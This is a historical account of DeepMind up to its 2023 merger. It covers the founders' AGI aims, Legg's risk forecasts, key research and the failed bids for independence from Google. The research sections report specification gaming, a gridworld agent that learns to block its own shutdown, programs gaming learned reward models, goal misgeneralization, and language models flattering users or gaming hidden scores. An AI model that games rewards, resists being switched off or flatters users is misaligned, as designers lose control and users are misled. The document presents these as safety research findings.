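# DeepMind before the merger: founding, AGI mission and safety ambitions, 2010–2023

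## Founding, the aim of general intelligence, and the founders' view of its dangers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in November 2010. Its aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Google bought the company in January 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Between those dates the lab became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Legg in particular thought that AGI might kill a great many people, and said so publicly within months of the founding.

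In 2010, AI programs each did one job, such as playing chess or recognising photographs, and most researchers regarded talk of anything broader as fringe. According to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, a former employer.

### The founders and their plan

Hassabis came to AI through games. At 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and before university he programmed *Theme Park*, a hit video game in which players run an amusement park. After a computer science degree at Cambridge he started a game studio, Elixir, and closed it in 2005 when its games sold poorly. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. *DeepMind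 and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, presents these as deliberate steps toward AI. A Cambridge Go teacher who knew Hassabis at 20 recalled that he had a list of things to get in place before he could start on AI.

Legg, a New Zealander, contributed the theoretical expertise. He was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He took this forecast seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under the theorist Marcus Hutter. His thesis was called "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at UCL.

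Suleyman was more interested in society than in algorithms. TIME describes him as a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. Hodson says that Hassabis, while still at school, told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. Suleyman, whose mother was a National Health Service nurse, later set up the lab's health division.

The three founders had a two-line business plan, which Hassabis repeated at Stanford in a conversation published by McDowell (2026): "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He meant the first step as building AGI and, ideally, learning what intelligence is along the way. For the second, he was thinking mainly of science and medicine. He recalled that British venture capitalists were "quite confused".

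Hassabis gave the technical version in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to improve itself rapidly past the human level. He argued against two routes to AGI. The first was symbolic AI, popular in the 1980s and 1990s, in which researchers wrote out by hand the rules a thinking system would need. Hassabis believed the mind was too subtle for that. The second was brain emulation, which meant copying the physical network of neurons. According to Hodson, he compared this to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Excel works. In an interview two days before the talk, published as The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he estimated that brain emulation was at least 50 years away from producing AGI.

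His own approach was between the two. He wanted to find the methods by which the brain learns, then implement them in whatever form suits a computer. One example was replay. Studies suggested that a sleeping brain replays the day's experiences and draws general lessons from them, and a program could do the same. A harder problem was how to get from perception to concepts, such as from seeing an image of streets to knowing what a city is. He said no good algorithm existed for this.

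How much neuroscience could contribute was doubtful. Hodson points out that very little is certain about how the brain works, and that in 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate. The plan could still work despite much of this uncertainty, because researchers can judge a learning program by its performance, even if the neuroscience that inspired it is wrong.

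The plan relied on two techniques, neural networks and reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, each layer feeding the next. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the output is useful, so nobody has to write down the rules for, say, spotting a ball on a screen. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that goes up when things go well. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the "agent", the coins and the payout are the "environment", and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased,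 a good agent will notice from its results and change its guess.

Games were the obvious place to test such programs. A game is self-contained, a program can play it thousands of times without hurting anybody, and people have already designed it to be challenging. Most importantly, it has what Hassabis at Stanford called a clear objective, because the score can serve as the reward. The lab therefore began with Atari video games of the 1970s. Few tasks outside games have a score that measures exactly what people want, which eventually becomes a problem for a method that relies on scores.

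### A formula for intelligence

If the goal is general intelligence, it helps to be able to say when one machine has more of it than another. Legg had worked on this before DeepMind existed, and he too spoke at the 2010 Summit, on "Universal measures of intelligence", according to the listing in *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). He and Hutter had started from definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had already offered and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics:

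Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate. Because there are infinitely many, they cannot all count equally, so each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of description.

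Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 3 and one with K = 5, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second gets a total of 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. An agent that scores 0.5 in both gets about 0.078. Their plain averages are equal, so the first agent leads only because it does better in the environment that takes fewer bits to describe. If its two scores were reversed, its total would fall to about 0.041. A perfect score in the more complex environment adds only as much to the total as a score of 0.25 in the simpler one.

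Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is using it, since a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average. Simple here means short to describe, not easy. An enormously complex environment is very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

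The resulting ranking fits the founders' ambition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores close to zero because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, ranks highest. It considers every possible environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it. The formula does not include any measure of which goals are worth achieving. The environment determines the reward, so a machine could score near the maximum while pursuing any goal that happened to be rewarded.

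K cannot be computed in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest for something requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and no general procedure can determine which programs will ever stop. The measure therefore cannot be used directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by sampling in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which Legg wrote at DeepMind. They generated programs at random, bit by bit, in a language with eight basic symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often by chance, in the proportion the formula requires, so K never has to be calculated. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a single round.

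A second, deeper weakness is that program length depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted, and Legg and Veness accepted that the choice matters for limited agents, meaning any that people can build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula never became a practical measure, and is best read as a precise statement of Legg's goal, which was breadth ahead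 of excellence at a single task.

### Legg's dates and Legg's fears

In June 2011, seven months after the founding, Legg answered a set of questions about AI risk for the blogging site LessWrong. Asked first when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming no catastrophe prevented it, he put the chance at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

Legg was also asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology playing some part, but he put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. These figures were conditional on the AI being built badly, so they are not his overall odds of extinction from AI. Even so, such a wide range is remarkable from the chief scientist of a company building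 AGI. He named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

He was less sure that AI would reach superintelligence overnight. He expected the human team that understood the first human-level system to scale it up before it began improving itself. After that, he thought progress "could be very fast, could be impossible". He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but thought the larger obstacle was cultural, since few researchers took seriously the idea of AGI within their lifetimes. He also saw a danger that, by the time the mainstream began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

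Legg called the question of whether to work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and did not know how a human-level system would work. He said some theory was useful, but abstract analysis would be very shaky without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI". A commenter objected that understanding AGI and trying to build it are separate activities, since one can study a space of possible designs, verify that it is safe, and only then explore inside it.

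The objection is logically sound, and Legg's reasoning does not by itself justify a company building AGI. The two positions differ on whether theory can get far enough ahead of working machines to verify anything. Legg had better grounds than most for doubting that it could, because he had spent years on this kind of theory, and its central object was an agent that no computer could run. His answer also suited his position as co-founder of a new lab that aimed to build AGI, and it left open what the lab should do if understanding and capability arrived together, with no time between them for safety work.

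Legg's forecast has barely changed. At the end of 2011 he repeated it and said he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 the separate abilities existed, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato, in 2022, was a fair candidate for a proto-AGI. In 2023 he told TIME that he stood by the 2028 date, and gave a 70 per cent chance that he and others would by then have solved the problem of making powerful systems behave as their creators intend. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same date. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 he still put the chance at 50 per cent and denied rivals' claims that AGI had arrived.

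Whether Legg has kept the same forecast for fifteen years depends on what "human-level" meant in 2011. According to The Decoder, he now distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole human range, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If "human-level" meant the typical person, his forecast has barely changed, but if it meant everything people can do, his median date is now later, in the early 2030s.

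### Investors and the sale to Google

Hodson reports that Hassabis also wanted the Summit talk for a chance to speak to Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the conference, and had spent a year trying to get invited. He succeeded, and Thiel supplied £1.4m of the £2m that DeepMind went on to raise. Later backers included Elon Musk and Horizons Ventures, the venture firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early and advised the company.

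Tallinn and Musk, who both backed DeepMind, became prominent voices on the dangers of AI. In 2010 hardly anyone outside a small circle believed AGI was possible in their lifetime, and that circle included both enthusiasts and people who feared it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, already known for warning about superintelligent machines, spoke at the same Summit as Hassabis and Legg. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, had given Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. Investors who feared AGI already accepted that it could be built, as DeepMind's business plan assumed. Thiel, by contrast, had told the 2009 Summit that he worried most about the Singularity taking too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline.

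Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Reported prices range from $400m to $650m. Hodson puts the price at $600m and the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000 per cent. Facebook and Musk had also courted the company.

Accounts differ on why the founders sold. DeepMind needed more money for salaries and computing power than start-up funding could easily sustain. Yet Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a way to pay for research by designing games, though Hodson relied largely on anonymous sources and Hassabis declined to be interviewed. Both accounts can be true, since a company with plenty of cash for a start-up could still need far more to build AGI. In 2017 the lab spent £200m on staff alone and lost £282m, which few game studios could have covered. Google also had a sympathetic owner in Larry Page, whose father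 had studied neural networks and who said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating to get Google's money and computers without its control, and the terms he obtained included an Ethics Board that reportedly had power over any AGI DeepMind built.

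## What the research achieved, and the safety work that grew out of it

When Google bought DeepMind, the lab was best known for a program that had taught itself to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Over the next nine years its programs beat the world's best Go players and predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins. The lab also began to study a weakness in its main technique, which is that a program trained to raise a score may do so in a way nobody wanted.

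### Atari from the screen

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the game screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network receives the last four frames together because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. It outputs one number for each available action, and a game has between 4 and 18 actions. Each number estimates how much more reward the program will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes moves at random to try new things.

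Nobody supplies the correct numbers, so training has to build them from the network's own estimates. After each action, the target is:

target = reward + discount × best next value

The discount is a little below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Suppose the program hits a brick in *Breakout* and gets a reward of 1, and the highest number it outputs for the next screen is 10. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network's estimate for the action was 9, it was 1.9 too low, and training adjusts the connections to bring the estimate closer to 10.9. Over millions of these updates, the estimates also come to reflect how earlier moves made later points possible.

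Earlier researchers had found that this kind of learning could fail badly with neural networks, partly because successive frames of a game are so similar. DQN therefore stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them. This resembles the replay in sleeping brains that Hassabis had described in 2010, although Mnih and colleagues credit earlier work on reinforcement learning. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without this replay.

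The 2013 program played seven games with the same settings. It beat all earlier learning programs on six and a human expert on three. In February 2015 the lab published results for 49 games in *Nature*, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 games and scored at least 75 on 29 of the 49. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get past a series of hazards before scoring anything, it did no better than random play. In 2020 a successor, Agent57, passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard set. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Agent57 relied on a "meta-controller" to manage its learning in the different games.

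DQN was less general than these results might suggest. The learning method was the same for every game, but the lab trained a fresh network for each one, so a network trained on *Breakout* had learned nothing about *Pong*. Critics also complained that such programs were brittle, and DeepMind's own researchers produced good evidence of this. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two programs, one of them an improved DQN, to cross a lava lake by a bridge on a small grid. A safe crossing earned about 40 points. When the researchers moved the bridge by one cell, the programs' average scores were −72.5 and −78.5. In some runs the program went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. A person would have looked for the lava anyway, but the programs had trained on only one layout and could cross it safely without learning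 to do so.

### Go and proteins

Go was much harder for computers than chess because it has far too many possible continuations to search. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search. The policy network suggested promising moves. It first learned to imitate some 30 million moves from human games, then improved by playing against copies of itself (self-play). The value network estimated who would win from a given position. During a game, the search used the policy network to choose which sequences of moves to explore, and the value network and fast simulated games to judge the resulting positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

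In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting from random play and training only against itself. A single network both proposed moves and evaluated positions, and the search no longer used fast simulated games. During training, the network learned to predict the moves that its own search had selected. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

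Later that year, AlphaZero used the same method to reach superhuman strength at chess and shogi as well. In 2019, MuZero learned its own model of how each game worked instead of being given the rules. AlphaStar, also in 2019, reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the video game *StarCraft II*, after learning from human replays and then from self-play.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 uses the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms to predict the position of every atom, and it estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The related sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to change together over the course of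 evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

In 2020 the lab entered AlphaFold in CASP, a blind test of predicting protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to laboratory results. In July 2022 DeepMind released over 200 million predicted structures. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

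AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out, not through reinforcement learning, the technique for which the lab was famous. The founders had planned to solve intelligence first and then apply it to science, but their greatest scientific success came from a specialised program before anyone had built AGI.

### When the score is wrong

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was one no human expert would have recommended, and it turned out to be excellent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) used the move to explain the difficulty of getting AI to find surprising solutions like this one without also exploiting bugs in a simulator, which is another surprising way to get a high score. In Go the difference hardly matters, because winning under the rules is exactly what the designers want. Most useful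 work, such as answering email or running a business, does not come with a score, and the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants it done.

A designer can write a reward function, the rule that turns a program's behavior into the score it is trained to raise, but that rule will usually leave something out. The program may then earn the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted, which is called specification gaming. This problem is a serious objection to the lab's original plan of working up from games.

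The 2017 gridworlds were a set of tests for this and related problems. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, with a visible reward that the program learns from and a hidden score that measures what the designers actually want. In the boat race, the program is supposed to sail clockwise round a track. It gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point for every move. If it repeatedly steps onto an arrow tile and back off, each pair of moves earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so 100 moves earn 50. Sailing round the track earns the same amount, as Leike and colleagues point out, so the visible reward doesn't favour laps. The hidden score counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so moving back and forth scores about zero.

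In some of the tests, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. In one, a box is in the program's path, and the program can push it into a corner, where nobody can get it out again. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points and moving it aside safely earns 43, so a program that maximises only the visible reward will push it into the corner. The hidden scores are 35 for the corner and 43 for the safe move.

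In four of the tests, including the boat race and the box, both of the programs that Leike and colleagues trained learned to collect high reward but did badly on the hidden score. In another test, a program might be switched off on its way to a goal, but it could press a button to prevent this. One program learned to press the button. The switch did not affect what the other learned, as expected in theory from its learning method.

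These tests could be criticized as unfair, since no program can satisfy a score it never sees. The researchers agreed that the failures were to be expected and were not the programs' fault, but replied that designers do leave things out of reward functions, so someone needs to find methods that handle such omissions. They also thought this problem more urgent than brittleness, because a brittle program loses reward and so has an incentive to improve, while a program with a faulty reward function has no incentive to fix it. This is a good case for doing the research, but grids this small cannot show how often such faults would arise in practice.

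### Learning the reward from people

If nobody can write down the right reward function, a program might learn it from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project between DeepMind and OpenAI, a rival laboratory. Legg co-authored this paper, the gridworlds paper and the 2018 paper.

Their method starts with a program that acts more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a total that fits these choices. The program trains on the reward model's output, which produces new clips for people to compare, and the process continues. The totals relate to the choices by a formula:

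P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted total rewards of the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is about 73 per cent. If people keep choosing the second, training adjusts the two totals until the prediction matches their choices.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never learned to finish the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game *Enduro*, it did better with human feedback than with the real score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could overtake any. At the US minimum wage, the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36,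 compared with $25 for the computing. The most persuasive result was a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do it from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

The same experiments showed how the method fails. For some tests the researchers replaced the human judges with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. When this feedback came only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the game, and a *Pong* player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues got a similar result in 2018 when they trained a new program with a finished reward model that no longer received corrections. The program's predicted reward kept rising while its real game score plummeted. Learning the reward function does not remove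 specification gaming, because the program can also game the learned version. Continued feedback helps if people notice what is going wrong.

The 2018 paper proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to extend the method to tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A person would train a simple assistant with a reward model, use that assistant to help judge a more capable program, then use that program to help judge the next. To train a program to write novels, for example, a person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar.

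The proposal depends on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. The analogy is weaker for things like business plans or new medicines, whose faults may take years to appear. They also said it was an open question whether one assistant's mistakes would grow larger in the next. They left aside whose preferences the system should follow, and did not present the proposal as a finished plan for making AI safe.

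Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee that a program learns the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a program that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the program learned to go to the end of the level instead.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports this in several of DeepMind's own systems. One program learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while accompanied by an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited them in the wrong order. The program followed the partner skilfully past every obstacle, repeatedly incurring penalties that it could see. The researchers also gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten examples of arithmetic in which it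 had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" even though the problem had no unknowns.

These failures are worse than ordinary breakdowns because the program keeps collecting penalties, while one that gets stuck does not. Some have a simple remedy. In a game where programs learned to collect shields against monsters, those trained only on short games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on longer games, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem, but designers can only add the situations they think of.

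### Language models and Sparrow

DeepMind began working on large language models, which learn to predict text, after years of work on games. Its most influential finding about them concerned how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. Larger models have more parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI researchers had earlier favoured size, recommending that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

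Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power. They attributed the difference from an earlier study, which had favoured putting more of the increase into model size, partly to that study's use of one fixed training schedule, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been. To test their prediction, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Gopher had used about the same computing power to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests and needed less computing power to run.

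The finding became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why developers now often use far more. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget but doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer.

Chinchilla became the basis of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind announced in September 2022. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presented Sparrow as a response to chatbots that invent facts, use discriminatory language or encourage unsafe behaviour. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) applied the 2017 methods to conversation. People chose the best of several replies, and the researchers used these choices to train reward models for helpfulness.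 People also tried to make the chatbot break particular rules, and the researchers used the results to train another reward model to detect violations. The 23 rules included not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Sparrow could also search the web and show its evidence.

Separate rules made human judgements more consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.53 when people judged whether a conversation broke any specific rule about harm, and 0.37 when they judged whether it was harmful in general.

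People trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The original model broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022). But training did not help with stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested this was partly because they had collected less data on upsetting topics, to protect the people doing the work, and partly because Sparrow could find web pages to support a bad answer. When Sparrow gave evidence, people judged the answer plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time, but a web page can support a false claim. DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for release, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

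### Human feedback and reward gaming since then

Training on human feedback became a standard way to make chatbots helpful, but models still learned to game human approval. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) cites as an example how OpenAI's chat models tended to flatter users in 2025. Developers have since added a great deal of training on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This is a partial return to the clear scores of DeepMind's games, and it has led to subtler ways of gaming the reward.

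Çağatan and Zhao also gave the 2017 gridworlds to four language models, in text form and without telling them the goal. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini used the old trick of stepping on and off one tile, while the Chinese model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps. GPT-5-mini's result was partly poor play, since Qwen also earned more visible reward, 24 points to 9. The tomato-watering test is better evidence of gaming. In that test, a program can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered, and GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 visible points but only 3.4 on the hidden score.

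When the researchers trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, further on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and then stopped looking for a safer one. Stating the goal partly helped. In the boat race, a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning had a hidden score of −9, which rose to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps. The reasoning version scored 48 without any instructions.

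## The ethics board, the attempt to leave Google's control, and the merger

DeepMind's founders attached two unusual conditions to the 2014 sale to Google. According to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, Google had to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the lab's work, and nobody could use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or intelligence gathering. The founders then spent years trying to win stronger protection, until Google ended the talks in April 2021.

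### What the Ethics Board could do

Google never made clear who sat on the board or how far its powers went. The fullest account comes from Hodson, who reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior London barristers drafted it. Under its terms, if DeepMind built AGI, the Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. A source familiar with the sale told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

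The evidence is thin because it rests on one anonymous source for the contract and another for the membership. Even if both sources were right, the agreement had gaps. It applied only once AGI existed, and somebody would have to decide when that was. Legg now expects several years to pass between "minimal" and full AGI, and the lab and its owner could dispute throughout that time whether the board's powers had begun. The agreement, as Hodson describes it, also covered only DeepMind's technology. Google Brain was doing its own research in California, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If Brain had built AGI first, the Ethics Board would have had no say.

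The contract would also have been hard to enforce. Once Google owned DeepMind, DeepMind could sue only if its directors decided to sue their own shareholder. The founders could have sued personally if they had signed in their own names, but Hodson mentions only the parties to the sale.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by DeepMind's early backer Elon Musk. The meeting settled nothing, according to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind written with Hassabis's cooperation. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that also aimed to build AGI and would compete with Google for researchers.

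OpenAI was partly a response to Google's control of DeepMind, but the fruitless meeting in August 2015 at most strengthened an existing plan. Altman had suggested to Musk in May that someone other than Google should get to AGI first, according to emails that became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

The episode exposed a problem with choosing the board. In 2015 few people took AGI seriously enough to be useful members, and some of them wanted to build it themselves. DeepMind had to share its thinking with possible competitors or do without their advice. Legg had warned in 2011 that large companies might start an arms race over AGI. By the end of 2015 DeepMind had a well-funded rival, OpenAI, whose founders gave the danger of AGI as a reason for building it.

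### Project Mario

The founders next tried to change who controlled DeepMind, in an effort known as Project Mario. In 2015 Google had reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside Google. Mallaby reports that the founders proposed a "3-3-3 board" with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either side would have needed the votes of two independents to reach a majority of five. An owner can normally replace a company's directors at will, so this was a lot to ask of Alphabet. The idea got as far as a term sheet in 2016, an outline of the main terms that usually comes before a binding contract.

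Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. The founders also planned to raise $5 billion elsewhere, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it. The full $5 billion would have covered roughly three years of DeepMind's administrative expenses at their 2021 level of £1,254m, or about $1.7 billion.

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the lab would become a "global interest company". It would have no shareholders and pay no dividends, and a charter would bind it to its mission. Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the founders' suggestions included using the same legal structure as a non-profit. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

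A second term sheet, in 2018, would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, which was much closer to what the research would cost. But a company without shareholders cannot raise money by selling shares, so it needs a funder willing to pay billions without owning any part of it, and Alphabet already owned all of DeepMind. The deal collapsed. Suleyman went on leave in August 2019 and moved to Google that December, after complaints about how he managed staff.

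DeepMind told its employees in April 2021 that the talks were over. In The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Vincent (2021) summarised Olson's report of the outcome. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, became responsible for reviewing the lab's future work. Olson did not report what happened to the original Ethics Board. DeepMind told Vincent that it had "of course" explored different structures over the years, and that it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

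The lab had therefore gone from a reported veto over Google's use of AGI to a review council staffed largely by Google. Both arrangements may have been in force for a time, since setting up a council to review current projects would not cancel a contract about a future technology. But there is no public evidence that the Ethics Board exercised any power.

### Money, staff and legal control

DeepMind depended on Google financially throughout the talks about leaving its control. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reports losses of £302.2m in 2017 and £470.2m in 2018, based on the filed accounts. Hodson's figure for 2017 was slightly lower. Staff costs nearly doubled in 2018 to £398m, almost four times that year's revenue of £102.8m. In 2019 the loss was £477m.

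Most of DeepMind's money came from Alphabet, as either revenue or debt. DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54m in 2017, almost all its revenue. At the end of 2018 it had debts of £1.04bn due within a year, and City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that it owed £883m of this to Alphabet. An outside lender would not normally have financed such a business on those terms, and DeepMind could not have repaid the debt from its own income.

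DeepMind later reported profits, but these did not make it independent. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) shows a profit of £61m for 2022, down from £102m for 2021. All the company's turnover came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. Turnover exceeded administrative expenses by between 7 and 10 per cent each year from 2021 to 2023, as one would expect if the group was paying the lab's costs plus a small margin. The directors also relied on Google's written assurance that it would keep supporting the company for at least another twelve months.

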